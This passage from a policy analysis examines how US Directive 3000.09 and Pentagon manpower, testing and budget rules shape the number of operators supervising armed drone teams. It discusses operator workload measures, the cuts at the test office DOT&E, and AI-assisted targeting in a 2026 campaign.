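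This exemption seems reasonable in most cases, because people can usually undo a mistake by switching the jammer off. But some effects continue after the jammer is off. A jammer that cuts a drone's control link may cause the drone to fall on a street, and one that disrupts satellite navigation can endanger civilian aircraft nearby. The governing sentence still requires a design that allows appropriate human judgment over such effects, and commanders may decide that a jammer near an airport needs closer supervision than one in a desert.

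### Software that proposes the targets

Much of the human judgment in a modern air campaign takes place before anyone activates a weapon, at a screen where software shows possible targets. The 2023 edition added an exclusion for systems that "are not weapon systems". These systems don't have to satisfy the governing sentence, which still applies to weapons under the four exemptions.

The exclusion probably applies to software that only gives advice. The department's dictionary includes "related equipment" in the term "weapon system", which could be read to include targeting software. But the definition refers to what a weapon needs to be self-sufficient, and a crew can fire most missiles without the software that suggested the target.

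The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how it combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritize targets during the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Anthropic's AI model Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning within the system.

Defense One (2026), citing fact sheets and other statements from US military units, reported more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of that campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. CENTCOM, the headquarters that ran the campaign, reported in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) that US forces had struck more than 11,000 targets by 28 March. By 6 April, the 38th day, CENTCOM's count had passed 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

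These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Many people also worked in parallel. If a hundred teams had each reviewed ten of the first thousand targets in a day, they would have had more than two hours for each target. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. The published counts do not include the number of reviewers, which an outsider would need to estimate the time spent on each target.

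Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, insisted that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. He also said that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, since software may search in seconds and leave people as much time as before to decide. Whether commanders gave people that time is disputed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the windows for reviewing targets were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises the related danger that the officers who review targets may rely too much on the system.

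On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Media reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

If those reports are right, the case resembles the loss of the Tornado in that reviewers had wrong information. Ten more seconds with the same outdated entry would not have helped, but an hour to compare it with recent images might have. The school may have been on a list drawn up well before the war, in which case the failure was in not updating old judgments and had little to do with the pace that day. Until the findings are public, Minab is weak evidence about reviewers' workload in particular.

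CSIS wants the directive to cover such software. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. CSIS reasons that the directive already defines these systems by what they do, so it shouldn't matter whether a system flies. CSIS also wants the United States to build software that can direct thousands of drones, and to develop the doctrine and training to go with it, so it isn't trying to slow the technology down.

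The proposal would close a gap if software began to order strikes by itself. It would do less than it appears to for software like Maven. As long as a person approves each target, such software falls outside CSIS's definition because it does not engage targets without human intervention. If the department went further and classed it as a semi-autonomous weapon, the governing sentence would apply, but the first exemption would spare it the senior review, and an officer could still approve a hundred targets an hour. Review would also be difficult in practice, because developers change such software constantly and substantial changes to a reviewed weapon's algorithms require another review.

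Tan asks for less, wanting the department to explain how its categories apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, and to say how tightly bound a target group must be. The request about target groups might do more to limit an operator's workload than CSIS's broader definition. If the department decided that a selection lapses when a formation scatters, an operator with forty drones would have to make many more decisions. The unit would then have to find more operators, accept fewer strikes, or spend less time on each decision.

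## Testing, training and the duties of commanders after fielding

Once a weapon is in service, the directive's best protection against overloaded operators is the duty it places on combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations. They must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "in a manner consistent with" the weapon's design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, procedures and approval. The Department of Defense imposed the same duty in 2012. The duty covers every weapon in scope, including those that never need senior review. Vincent reported planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose commander would also have this duty if that headquarters became a combatant command.

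Suppose the Army tests a system of twelve attack drones with a crew of three, and the crew does well. The Army then designs its procedures and training for crews of three. Two years later, a commander short of people assigns one soldier to all twelve drones. As with the unit that went from four drones per operator to twenty, the directive probably doesn't require a new senior review. But the commander is arguably no longer using the drones consistently with their testing, training or procedures. If that is right, three soldiers have become the minimum crew, even though the directive doesn't specify that number.

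"Consistent with" is looser than "the same as", so the phrase is probably best read as requiring commanders to respect the conditions on which the test results depend. Crew size is one such condition, since three people may notice alerts that one would miss, but the day of the test is not. On this reading, one soldier with twelve drones would breach the duty unless someone had tested that arrangement, but giving a crew of three a thirteenth drone probably would not.

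Under a strict version of this reading, if two of the three soldiers were wounded, the third would have to stop using the drones in the middle of a battle. The deputy secretary's waiver would not help, because it covers only the senior review. The Army could avoid the problem by testing a procedure for short-handed crews, such as landing eight of the twelve drones and continuing to fly four. Without such a procedure, a commander could reasonably argue that the drafters did not mean to disarm a unit because it had taken casualties.

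### Who writes the test plan

The argument depends on a test with a known crew. Developmental tests check whether a weapon meets its technical requirements, and operational tests check whether troops can fight with it. The 2023 directive requires both for every weapon in scope, "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees the program. A service therefore can't skip these tests even when it buys a cheap drone through a fast-track program.

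The service that develops the weapon also plans and runs the tests. In the Army, a test command separate from the office buying the weapon runs operational tests. Under the 2023 edition, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Senate-confirmed official above the services, approves operational test plans for major programs and any others under DOT&E oversight. The service can approve its own plans for all other programs.

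DOT&E also oversees the standards for realistic testing, including what data testers must collect. The office could use this power to require every test of a drone team to record the number of operators, their shift length and their workload. The directive permits such a standard but does not require it.

In December 2024, DOT&E issued more detailed rules. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets general policy, and *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (Department of Defense, 2024) governs the planning documents. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and cites Directive 3000.09 as part of its authority. A later guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) covers developmental testing of autonomous systems. Manuals like these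 would be a convenient place for a rule on test crews, since DOT&E could add one without revising the directive.

Some existing testing terms already concern the crew. Tests of weapons that need senior review must assess "suitability", the Pentagon's term for whether troops can operate and sustain a weapon in the field. It traditionally covers human factors, manpower and training. Federal law describes the purpose of operational testing in terms of "typical military users", so the manufacturer's engineers would be a poor choice of crew. For cybersecurity tests, according to *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), DOT&E requires representative users and a representative environment, which may include operators, training and procedures.

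The Army tested the Gray Eagle, an armed drone, in a realistic setting. *U.S. Army Gray Eagle UAS Completes Initial Operational Testing and Evaluation* (Rees, 2013) describes how the Army operated the aircraft from Edwards Air Force Base in California to support a brigade training at Fort Irwin. A brigade on exercise asks for help at inconvenient moments, as it would in war. For commanders to meet their duty, the test record must also include how many soldiers operated how many aircraft, for how long, and how busy they were, because even a realistic test with ample crew is weak evidence of how a smaller crew would perform.

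### How testers can measure workload

The directive does not require testers to measure workload. Testers who choose to measure it usually use a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, operators rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. In the full version, they also choose which factor in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times an operator chooses a factor becomes its weight.

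Here is an invented result for the soldier with twelve drones:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted products total 1,115, which divided by 15 gives a score of 74. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 57.5. If the Army had set a maximum of 60, the soldier's workload would be acceptable by the plain average but far too high by the weighted score. The scale has no agreed point at which workload becomes excessive, so an official would have to choose both the method and the limit.

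A. H. Roscoe and G. A. Ellis developed a workload scale for test pilots that would be easier to turn into a rule (reproduced in Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The pilot answers a few questions to reach a rating from 1 to 10. The rating is 10 if the pilot had to abandon the task, and 7 to 9 if the pilot finished but the workload was not tolerable. Lower ratings depend on whether the workload was satisfactory or only tolerable. "No operator may report more than 6 in a realistic test" would be a usable performance standard, and testers could add drones until operators began to report 7.

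Both scales depend on what operators notice and are willing to admit. A soldier who wants the system to succeed, or who doesn't want to look weak, may report a lower number. An inattentive operator who misses half the alerts has fewer decisions to make and might honestly describe the session as easy.

Testers should therefore compare the questionnaires with recorded response times and missed alerts. A civil drone test report available from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, shows that the basic method is practical. It has separate sections for crew characteristics, a NASA-TLX assessment, human factors observations and post-test interviews.

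### What certification covers

The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This certification does not show whether an operator is rested or free of distractions when using the weapon.

An operator's certification remains valid in the fourteenth hour of a shift with twelve drones in the air. This is a serious gap for fatigue, because crew size often determines who gets to rest. Three soldiers can cover 24 hours in eight-hour shifts, but one soldier can't do so without sleeping on duty or leaving the drones unsupervised.

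Training can still support the objector's case indirectly. If every exercise in the course assigned twelve drones to a crew of three, the soldiers learned to divide the work, perhaps with one watching the map, one checking targets and one talking to headquarters. A soldier alone at the console has to do all three jobs and may never have practiced that. The commander's duty refers to "operator training" separately from certification, so a valid certificate doesn't establish that the use is consistent with the operator's training.

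The certification clause also covers only operators. Commanders must have training and procedures that help them understand the weapon, but the clause does not require them to be certified. This omission is odd if, as the US government argues, a commander can supply much of the necessary judgment when ordering the launch. The directive doesn't specify how often operators must recertify, or whether they must do so when the number of drones changes.

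### Rewriting the procedures

The military departments write the tactics, techniques and procedures for their weapons and must review them periodically. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops the joint versions. The directive does not set a minimum crew for either kind or require the senior reviewers to approve a revision, so if the Army's procedures call for a crew of three, the Army can change them to one.

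The services need this freedom because procedures written before a war are often wrong about something, and the people using the weapon are usually the first to find out. A review could also lead the Army to increase the crew from three to four. But the freedom means that the office short of operators may belong to the same service that decides how many the procedures require.

Rewriting the procedures does not fully solve the commander's problem, because the duty also covers testing and training. Even if the manual now calls for one operator, testers used three. On this reading, the Army would need to test the system with one operator before a combatant commander could use it that way. This is the strongest argument for treating the duty as a minimum. In practice, however, a commander in the field will have the manual and may never have seen the test report.

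The rules on retesting don't close this gap. After the first operational test, changes to "the system" must be tested again to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The 2023 text adds continuing monitoring to identify when changes in "system design or operational environment" call for more tests. Moving from three operators to one changes neither the drone's design nor the place where it operates. The argument that personnel are part of the system is weaker here, because the retesting clause goes on to discuss software and "operating states", which suggests that the drafters meant the machine.

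Monitoring changes in "use" is a condition of senior review. For weapons exempt from that review, such as guns that defend bases and ships, the directive requires only monitoring of design and environment.

### Confidence in an untested crew

An official might also approve a smaller crew by extrapolating from tests already done. Under the 2012 text, someone could have objected that tests with three operators do not "ensure" anything about a crew of one. The 2023 standard of "sufficient confidence" makes it easier for the official to answer that the trend in the results is reassuring enough.

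The change in wording is smaller than it appears, since the 2023 edition's section on testing still gives its aim as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. Testers can't try every crew in every setting, so some extrapolation is legitimate, but it is unreliable for workload. In the earlier queue example, the average response took 53 seconds with two drones and 82 seconds with six. A straight line through those results would predict about 2 minutes 12 seconds for thirteen drones. The queue model predicts 30 minutes, because an operator who is busy 98% of the time almost never catches up.

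A test with six drones may justify some confidence about seven but very little about thirteen. If the department decides that such a test is enough, the directive doesn't require anyone to publish the reasoning.

### Who would object

If the commander with one operator has breached the duty, someone inside the department has to notice and act. A superior could order a larger crew, an inspector general could investigate, or the service could complain that the commander is misusing its weapon. The directive doesn't assign anyone to inspect crews in the field, require commanders to report them, or give outsiders a way to challenge them.

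Internal enforcement can work well, since armed forces are used to following rules that no court enforces. A pilot who ignores a safety rule can lose the right to fly, but that rule usually tells the pilot plainly what to do. Here the superior would first have to find the test report, establish that it assumed three operators, decide that the number mattered to the result, and then overrule a commander who has no spare soldiers. A superior who also needs the drones in the air has little reason to do this.

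Much therefore depends on whether independent testers insist on a realistic crew and document that crew before the weapon reaches the unit. DOT&E is the office best placed to insist on this, but it has lost most of its staff since 2025.

### The cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career rank. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

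*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports another possible reason. Sources said the decision was partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project.

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at 94 personnel, which made the reduction "more than 50%". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office counted 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The cut from 126 to 30 authorized civilian positions was 76%.

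The office has since regained some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the auditors' report, breaks them down by area:

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
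| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column evidently leaves out some of the 126 positions, but the recovery has still been uneven. Space and cyber had 18 positions in January 2026, three-quarters of their earlier 24. Air, naval and land warfare, which presumably oversee most armed drones, had 19 of their earlier 48. The reorganization also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

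The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the missing programs had finished testing, merged with others or been canceled, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 active weapons lost their independent testers. DOT&E also decided that some programs no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff still have more to do. Once the office had recovered to 45 authorized civilian positions, it had about 3.8 programs for each, up from 2.1 before the cuts, and fewer contractors to help.

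DOT&E staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in a larger office, but they also know best what they no longer have time to check. Military Times points out that the finding concerns a risk, and that GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a problem the office had missed.

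The most important figure for the twelve drones may be the number of programs DOT&E oversees in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track process for prototyping and fielding weapons. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110. If the drones are among the other 95 or so, the Army still has to test them realistically but doesn't need DOT&E to approve its test plan. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid some testing requirements.

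### The dispute since then

Supporters of the cuts can argue that the services still do the testing and that a second layer of review takes time, and that delay in a war also leads to deaths. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Former senior defense officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

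The argument about speed is stronger for a faulty radio than for an overloaded operator. Troops will soon notice the fault in the radio and complain. A crew that is too small may seem adequate for months, until many alerts arrive at once, so discovering the problem in use could have very serious consequences.

Congress responded in its fiscal 2026 defense act by requiring the department to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. This is a kind of staffing rule for testers, and it has the same weakness as "appropriate levels of human judgment", because Congress and the department can disagree about what is enough. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office missed the 60-day deadline and still hadn't submitted it in May 2026.

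Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E on 23 March 2026, according to her official biography, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported that at her confirmation hearing the year before, she promised to press for "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", though not at the expense of live testing. Automation could help a small staff analyze response times from thousands of simulated alerts, but it is less useful for finding out how a tired soldier copes at night. By June 2026, the office was analyzing its own workforce and workload.

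In a letter released in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked how the department would make up for the lost expertise and whether it planned to drop more programs from the oversight list. They also complained that it had not acted on any of 13 recommendations from an earlier GAO audit, which found that the department's test policies did not fully reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early and getting repeated feedback from users. Such feedback would be an easy way to discover that twelve drones are too many for one operator.

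The letter also objected to the disappearance of DOT&E's annual reports. On 30 July 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of the reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (2026). The documents were still online in mid-August, but by the end of the month readers needed a Defense Department access card to open them, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

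That concern is reasonable, since AI makes it easy to combine details from decades of documents. But the law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has already reposted the old ones, so the restriction does little to keep their contents secret and matters more for future reports. To check whether a commander is using a weapon consistently with its testing, an outsider needs to know how it was crewed in the test and how it is crewed in the field, and the military has rarely had much reason to publish either.

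## Manpower rules, commanders and budgets

Directive 3000.09 does not set the number of operators in a drone unit. Engineers propose a number when they design the weapon, manpower officials convert it into posts, budget officials decide how many posts to pay for, and a commander divides the work among the people present. The rules for these steps apply to weapons and units in general, and several are older than the directive.

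### Designing a weapon around its crew

Human systems integration covers crew numbers, workload, training and interface design in US weapons acquisition. Its main rulebook is DoD Instruction 5000.95, from 2022, which the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) teaches to program managers as the governing text. According to DAU's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, managers must plan for a weapon's users from early in the program until the end of the weapon's life. The goal is to optimize "total system performance and TOC" while ensuring that users can complete their mission. TOC, or total ownership cost, is everything the department pays to buy, run and support the weapon.

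This requirement is procedural, since the manager has to plan for the crew but can settle on any number. The goal can also lead to either a larger or a smaller crew. Operators are expensive, so cutting a crew from three to one is an easy way to lower ownership cost. Performance should fall if the remaining operator misses alerts, but the Air Force experiment with simulated munitions suggests that a manager who measured only targets hit might see a saving with no loss of performance.

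Congress has also made human systems integration a legal duty. A briefing hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association, quotes a 2019 law that requires the secretary of defense to "coordinate and manage" these activities in all acquisition programs, but this duty does not require a particular result. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) also requires an engineer working for the program manager to see that risks in this area are "identified and managed". The program's engineering plan must cover the subject as one of several specialties, but the official who approves the plan can waive that part.

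The Department of Defense's technical standard *MIL-STD-46855A*, from May 2011, comes much closer to the directive's concern. It requires designers to compare how long each task takes with how long the operator has for it, and to check which tasks may happen at the same time. They must also consider how people perform in "sustained and continuous operations", which would include long, uneventful shifts. For critical tasks, they must identify the number of people needed, the likelihood and severity of human error, and any attention problems that arise when one person does several things at once. A separate workload analysis must cover each individual and the whole team, to "avoid overloading or underloading" them.

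An honest analysis of this kind would reveal the problem in the earlier queue example, where one operator can't handle several simultaneous alerts before the deadline. Designers could learn this before anyone built a console and use the result to propose a crew size, since the standard lists "preliminary manning levels" among the uses of the analysis.

It still doesn't set a minimum standard for workload. Designers, like the weapon's testers, compare the workload with "performance criteria" that someone else has to supply. When the analysis shows a mismatch between people and machine, the prescribed remedy is "changing the design or restructuring the tasks". That could mean giving half the drones to a second operator, but a simpler screen might be enough. The Department of Defense says in the foreword that it kept the provisions "somewhat general" to avoid being too restrictive.

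A military standard also binds a manufacturer only if the contract includes it. The office buying the drones can leave out the workload analysis or ask for a shorter one. If it buys finished drones from a catalog, the manufacturer has already designed the console, and an analysis can only show whether the department should have bought a different drone.

### A minimum that works as a maximum

The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Manpower Management* (Directive 1100.4, 2005) requires the armed forces to accomplish national military objectives "with a minimum of manpower". This means using as few people as will do the job, so it works as an upper limit on crews. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, shows the 2005 text as current and unamended. The department's leaders have therefore ordered the services both to allow appropriate human judgment over force and to use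 as few people as possible.

The two orders don't necessarily conflict. Directive 1100.4 bases manpower requirements on workload and sets them at the lowest level "necessary to accomplish mission and performance objectives". If the objectives for a team of twelve drones include stopping a mistaken attack in time, and this takes three operators, three is the minimum. If the only objective is to hit targets, one might be enough. The rule is a performance standard, but it takes its objectives from other documents. The Army War College's *Manpower Considerations* (2023) acknowledges that the aims of using the fewest people and getting the best performance are "often in tension".

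One sentence in Directive 1100.4 requires officials to change the program, mission or function that creates a need for manpower before they change the manpower itself. On a strict reading, the Army would have to reduce a drone crew's work before cutting the crew from three to one. It couldn't make the cut first and hope that better software would arrive later. This is a better protection against thin crews than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it applies to the number of posts. A commander with three soldiers in posts can put only one of them on shift without changing the manpower requirement.

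Another sentence weakens the protection by requiring the services to plan for people according to validated requirements but also "within fiscal limits and acceptable levels of risk". The services can therefore agree that a unit needs sixteen operators but pay for only twelve.

Directive 1100.4 also calls for a manpower estimate when a weapon comes up for a milestone decision. It cites section 2434 of title 10, which concerned major programs. Congress has since reorganized the acquisition laws, so the citation is out of date, but the directive still calls for estimates. AcqNotes, a reference site for program managers, reports in *Manpower Estimates* that the Pentagon's personnel office reviews them. The site advises that the estimate should match the staffing assumed in the program's cost and affordability documents. This is sensible, because otherwise the department could approve a weapon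 it could not afford to operate. But if the cost document assumed one operator for twelve drones, the easiest way to match it is to estimate one operator.

The manpower estimate is a procedural requirement, and a separate provision tends to lower the number in it. The services must address "manpower affordability" early and, where appropriate, set manpower goals so that a program does not need more people than they can pay for. The goal sets a maximum crew size, and the directive doesn't pair it with a minimum.

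DoD Instruction 1100.22 covers which jobs should go to military personnel, civilians or contractors. The Department of War's *DoW Instructions* lists it as current and last changed in December 2017. Johnson and Khachatryan, in *Revisiting the Criteria for Military Essentiality in Total Force Manpower Management*, explain that the department restricts military posts more than any other kind because it needs service members to ensure the legitimate use of force. The instruction can therefore keep a contractor from firing an armed drone, but it doesn't limit how many armed drones a soldier may operate. One of its principles might help the objector. As the Army War College summarizes the policy, the department should staff its forces to keep the risk of mission failure or loss of government control low to moderate, and reducing that risk can come before saving money. A person could argue that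 one operator with forty drones has lost control of them, although the drafters were probably thinking of contractors taking over government work.

The under secretary for personnel and readiness is responsible for both manpower rules. That office is not part of the working group that prepares autonomous weapons for senior review, so the officials who know most about crew requirements may not get a chance to compare those requirements with the service's plan.

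### The two-person crew of the MQ-9

Some service rules do set numbers for crew size and rest. The Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has a basic crew of two. A pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. A squadron short of people can't give one crew five aircraft on its own authority. Air Force flight rules also require crew members to have at least 12 hours off before a flying duty period, and they limit how long that period can last. Higher headquarters can approve exceptions.

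The crew rule sets a minimum staffing level. The rest rule is harder to classify because it does not guarantee a particular amount of time for any aircraft or decision. But it requires the Air Force to supply several crews for a patrol that continues day and night, and it directly addresses fatigue, which operator certification under Directive 3000.09 does not.

These rules show that a service can operate an armed drone under a fixed crew requirement. The two-person rule protects the crew's judgment, but largely as a side effect, because the MQ-9 needs a pilot mainly to fly it. That makes the rules less useful as a model for swarms. Once software does the flying, the main reason for one pilot per aircraft disappears, even if judging targets is as hard as before. As early as 2009, the Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft proposed letting one pilot control up to four aircraft and estimated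 how many pilots this would save.

A rule about the number of people at the controls of each aircraft also doesn't ensure that a squadron has enough people to relieve them. In April 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Air Force had run its drone units with fewer than ten crews per round-the-clock patrol, the number the Air Force considered best. Heavy workloads left pilots too little time for training. The auditors recommended that the Air Force set a minimum ratio of crews to patrols, below which the risk to the mission and to safety would be unacceptable.

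The written rules differ in who can relax them as well as in what they require:

| Rule | Kind of rule | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.95 on human systems integration | Procedural requirement | The official who approves the engineering plan can waive that plan's coverage of the subject |
| MIL-STD-46855A on workload analysis | Procedural requirement, with a loose performance standard for the design | The office that writes the contract |
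| Manpower estimates | Procedural requirement | The department's leaders, by amending Directive 1100.4, and Congress where a statute applies |
| Directive 1100.4 on manpower | Performance standard that favors small crews | The department's leaders, by amending it |
| Instruction 1100.22 on types of personnel | Nothing about numbers | The question doesn't arise |
| Air Force crew rules for the MQ-9 | Staffing floor | Higher headquarters in the Air Force |

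### How three operators become one and a half

Suppose the Army wants a team of twelve attack drones available day and night (all figures here are invented). The engineers' concept assigns four drones to each operator, so three operators must be on shift at all times.

Manpower officials then have to work out how many soldiers that takes. Three eight-hour shifts a day make 21 shifts a week, and each shift has three seats, so there are 63 seats to fill each week. After leave, illness and courses, a soldier can work four shifts a week on average. The team therefore needs 15.75 operators, which the officials round up to 16.

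The estimated posts must now be funded. *Optimizing Total Force Management* (Wolfanger, Belcher and colleagues, 2021) describes manpower management as the processes by which the services both "define and fund" the posts in each unit. The number of posts defined can differ from the number funded, and an Army unit's official documents have separate columns for the strength it requires and the strength it may fill. If a soldier costs $100,000 a year and a drone costs $20,000, dropping four posts pays for twenty more drones every year. Suppose the Army authorizes 12 posts.

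Authorized posts can stay empty because the Army has trained too few operators or because people leave faster than it replaces them. Suppose ten of the twelve posts are filled, and the unit's commander then lends two of those ten soldiers to guard the base.

| Stage | Operators | Average number on shift | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower estimate | 16 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Authorized posts | 12 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
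| Soldiers assigned | 10 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Soldiers available | 8 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

The engineers can still point to a design for four drones per operator, but the ratio has doubled to eight. Nobody ever proposed eight. Each official made a fairly small decision with some reason behind it.

The average also does not show how bad the worst shifts are. Eight soldiers working four shifts each can put two people on eleven of the week's shifts and one person on the other ten. With the figures from the queue example, a full crew of three responds too late to about 25% of alerts. Two operators with six drones each are late for 33%, and one operator with twelve is late for 82%. Over the week, the eight soldiers respond too late to 56% of alerts.

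Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve these steps. Budget cuts and vacancies don't trigger a new senior review, and the operators' training certificates remain valid. The commander, who has a duty to use weapons consistently with their testing, might catch the problem, but by then the people are missing and the commander has to find a remedy without them.

The manpower rules offer slightly more protection. Under Directive 1100.4, the under secretary for personnel must coordinate on proposed changes during the budget year that depart from the planned level of authorized posts. That would cover a sudden cut from 12 posts to 8, but not a vacancy, the two soldiers on guard duty, or the original decision to fund 12 posts instead of 16, which is part of ordinary planning. The services must also monitor performance measures that indicate whether a unit is accomplishing its mission.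 If the Army chose late responses as one of these measures, officials would see the shortage in the data.

Staffing can also increase. A commander may bring in two extra soldiers before an operation, a service may decide after an exercise that sixteen operators were too few, and Congress can add people. But most of the routine pressure is toward fewer people, because each official has a limited budget or number of soldiers, and late responses on a night shift do not appear in anyone's accounts.

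### What the commander can still decide

The commander controls the roster, the length of shifts, operators' other tasks and, most importantly, the number of drones in the air. With only one operator available, the commander can launch four drones and leave eight on the ground. This keeps the ratio at four drones per operator, so the shortage reduces the unit's coverage rather than the attention each drone receives.

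But grounding eight drones is unattractive in combat, because the loss is obvious and troops who needed them will complain. If one operator flies all twelve, the extra risk is invisible until something goes wrong, and the harm may fall on people outside the unit.

Commanders can also reduce operators' work without changing the ratio. They can send the drones where civilians are unlikely to be, tell operators to approve targets only in a small area, or stop headquarters from sending chat messages during an attack. Stopping the messages would have helped some of the sailors in the Tomahawk experiment. These measures may help an operator more than an extra colleague would, but a table of posts cannot include them.

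The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) preserved this discretion when Hegseth put a single official in charge of most unmanned programs. The manager can bring organizations and their staff under central direction, but that authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager can therefore influence how many drones and operators a unit receives, but the commander decides how to use them.

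### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has made several decisions that will greatly increase the number of drones. Its fiscal 2026 budget request, published in June 2025, gave autonomy its own section for the first time, at $13.4 billion. The request had no matching figure for the people who would operate the systems. Their pay comes from the military personnel accounts, which the services justify by type of pay and allowance, not by weapon. An outsider can find out how much the department wants to spend on drones but can't calculate the spending per drone operator.

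This separation is innocent, since the services have budgeted for pay this way for decades and a soldier may operate drones for only part of the week. The Department of War's annual manpower report to Congress, the *Defense Manpower Profile Report*, states that its requirements are "a snapshot in time" and reflect efforts to balance readiness, capability and cost. But the separation makes it easy for Congress to pay for the machines in one year without noticing that it has not paid for their crews.

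The portfolio manager could make drone production depend on staffing. In the June 2026 memo, Hegseth gave the manager power to direct changes to the budgets of unmanned programs, with the deputy secretary settling disputes. The manager decides when a drone is ready for mass production, oversees operational tests and the development of tactics, and can halt fielding as far as the law allows. The manager must also oversee an analysis of everything a unit needs besides the machine, which in the Pentagon's standard list includes organization, training and personnel. With these powers, the manager could, for example, refuse to start mass production until a service had funded three operators for every twelve drones.

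The memo does not require this. It contains no operator ratio, and it states that "Speed of execution is paramount." The board that advises the manager includes the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and the secretaries of the military departments. The under secretary for personnel is not a named member, though the deputy secretary can add others.

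The memo also exempts unmanned-systems posts, programs and personnel from hiring freezes and personnel cuts. This may be the closest the recent decisions come to protecting operators. It would have prevented some of the losses in the example above if "billets" (posts) covers the soldiers in drone units as well as the staff who buy the drones. But the exemption protects the number of posts without linking it to the number of drones. If the Army had 75 protected operators and 300 drones, it could buy another 300 and go from four drones per operator to eight without cutting a post.

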